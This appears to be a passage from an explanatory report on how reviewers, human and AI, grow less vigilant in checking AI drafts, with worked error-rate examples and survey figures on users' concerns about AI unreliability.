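This calculation requires the reviewer to know the error rate. If 20% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 2% do, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but lets ten times as many errors through. Counting the time lost to those errors, the net loss averages 33.5 minutes per draft. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.85%, a firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

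Lijo tested how understating the error rate affects an AI reviewer rather than people. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

People may also become less vigilant without deciding to. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that people detect a signal less often the rarer it is and the longer they monitor for it. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. That may have made the radiologists less careful with the wrong suggestions that followed, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw errors from the start.

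Less careful checking can cancel out a modest improvement in the model. In the report example, if the share of drafts with an error falls from 20% to 12% and reviewers stop checking in response, 12 in every 100 reports go out with an error, slightly more than the 11 before. If the share falls to 5%, the finished reports are better even with no checking. Careless review is therefore most dangerous when a model is good enough that reviewers trust it but still makes errors fairly often.

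A March 2026 paper cited by Axios found that service workers failed to validate AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Managers could address this by regularly planting a few known errors in drafts and measuring how many the staff catch. Staff would also encounter errors more often.

### What users and professionals say

Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the largest survey of what worries AI users. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries over one week in December 2025, asking whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". People could raise several concerns, and Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

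| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |

The unreliability category covers hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking. None of the 13 published categories is about missing context. Some users may have described missing context as inaccuracy, and others may never have noticed it, so the lack of a category doesn't show that users consider it unimportant.

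The wording also invited people to talk about how AI might develop rather than about problems in their own work. A separate analysis of the whole interviews, which comes closer to capturing those problems, found that 37% of respondents described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced it themselves.

Nearly half of the lawyers in the study had found AI unreliable firsthand, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report actual benefits for decision-making. Of the 47 Yale students who revised their notes, 55% agreed that the AI note left out important details, but 66% agreed that such a note would be helpful as a first draft.

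Other professionals also use AI often but have some concerns. Anthropic interviewed 1,250 people, including 125 scientists, about AI at work and found mostly positive views, with worries about a few topics such as security. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 report by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which 74% of physicians said they used AI daily, up ten percentage points from a year earlier.

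Continuing to use a tool despite its errors can be reasonable. In the worked example, someone who loses two hours to each mistake would still save time by using unchecked drafts that are wrong one time in five. But heavy use doesn't show that the errors are harmless, because the person who saves time may not be the one harmed by the mistake. Anthropic's sample also consists of active users, so it excludes people who gave up on Claude because of its errors.

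People's own reports of checking are even weaker evidence. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. In it, 70% thought AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked at least some of the time. In the experiment with hedged medical answers, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but the researchers' software recorded a click on any link for only 31% to 35%.
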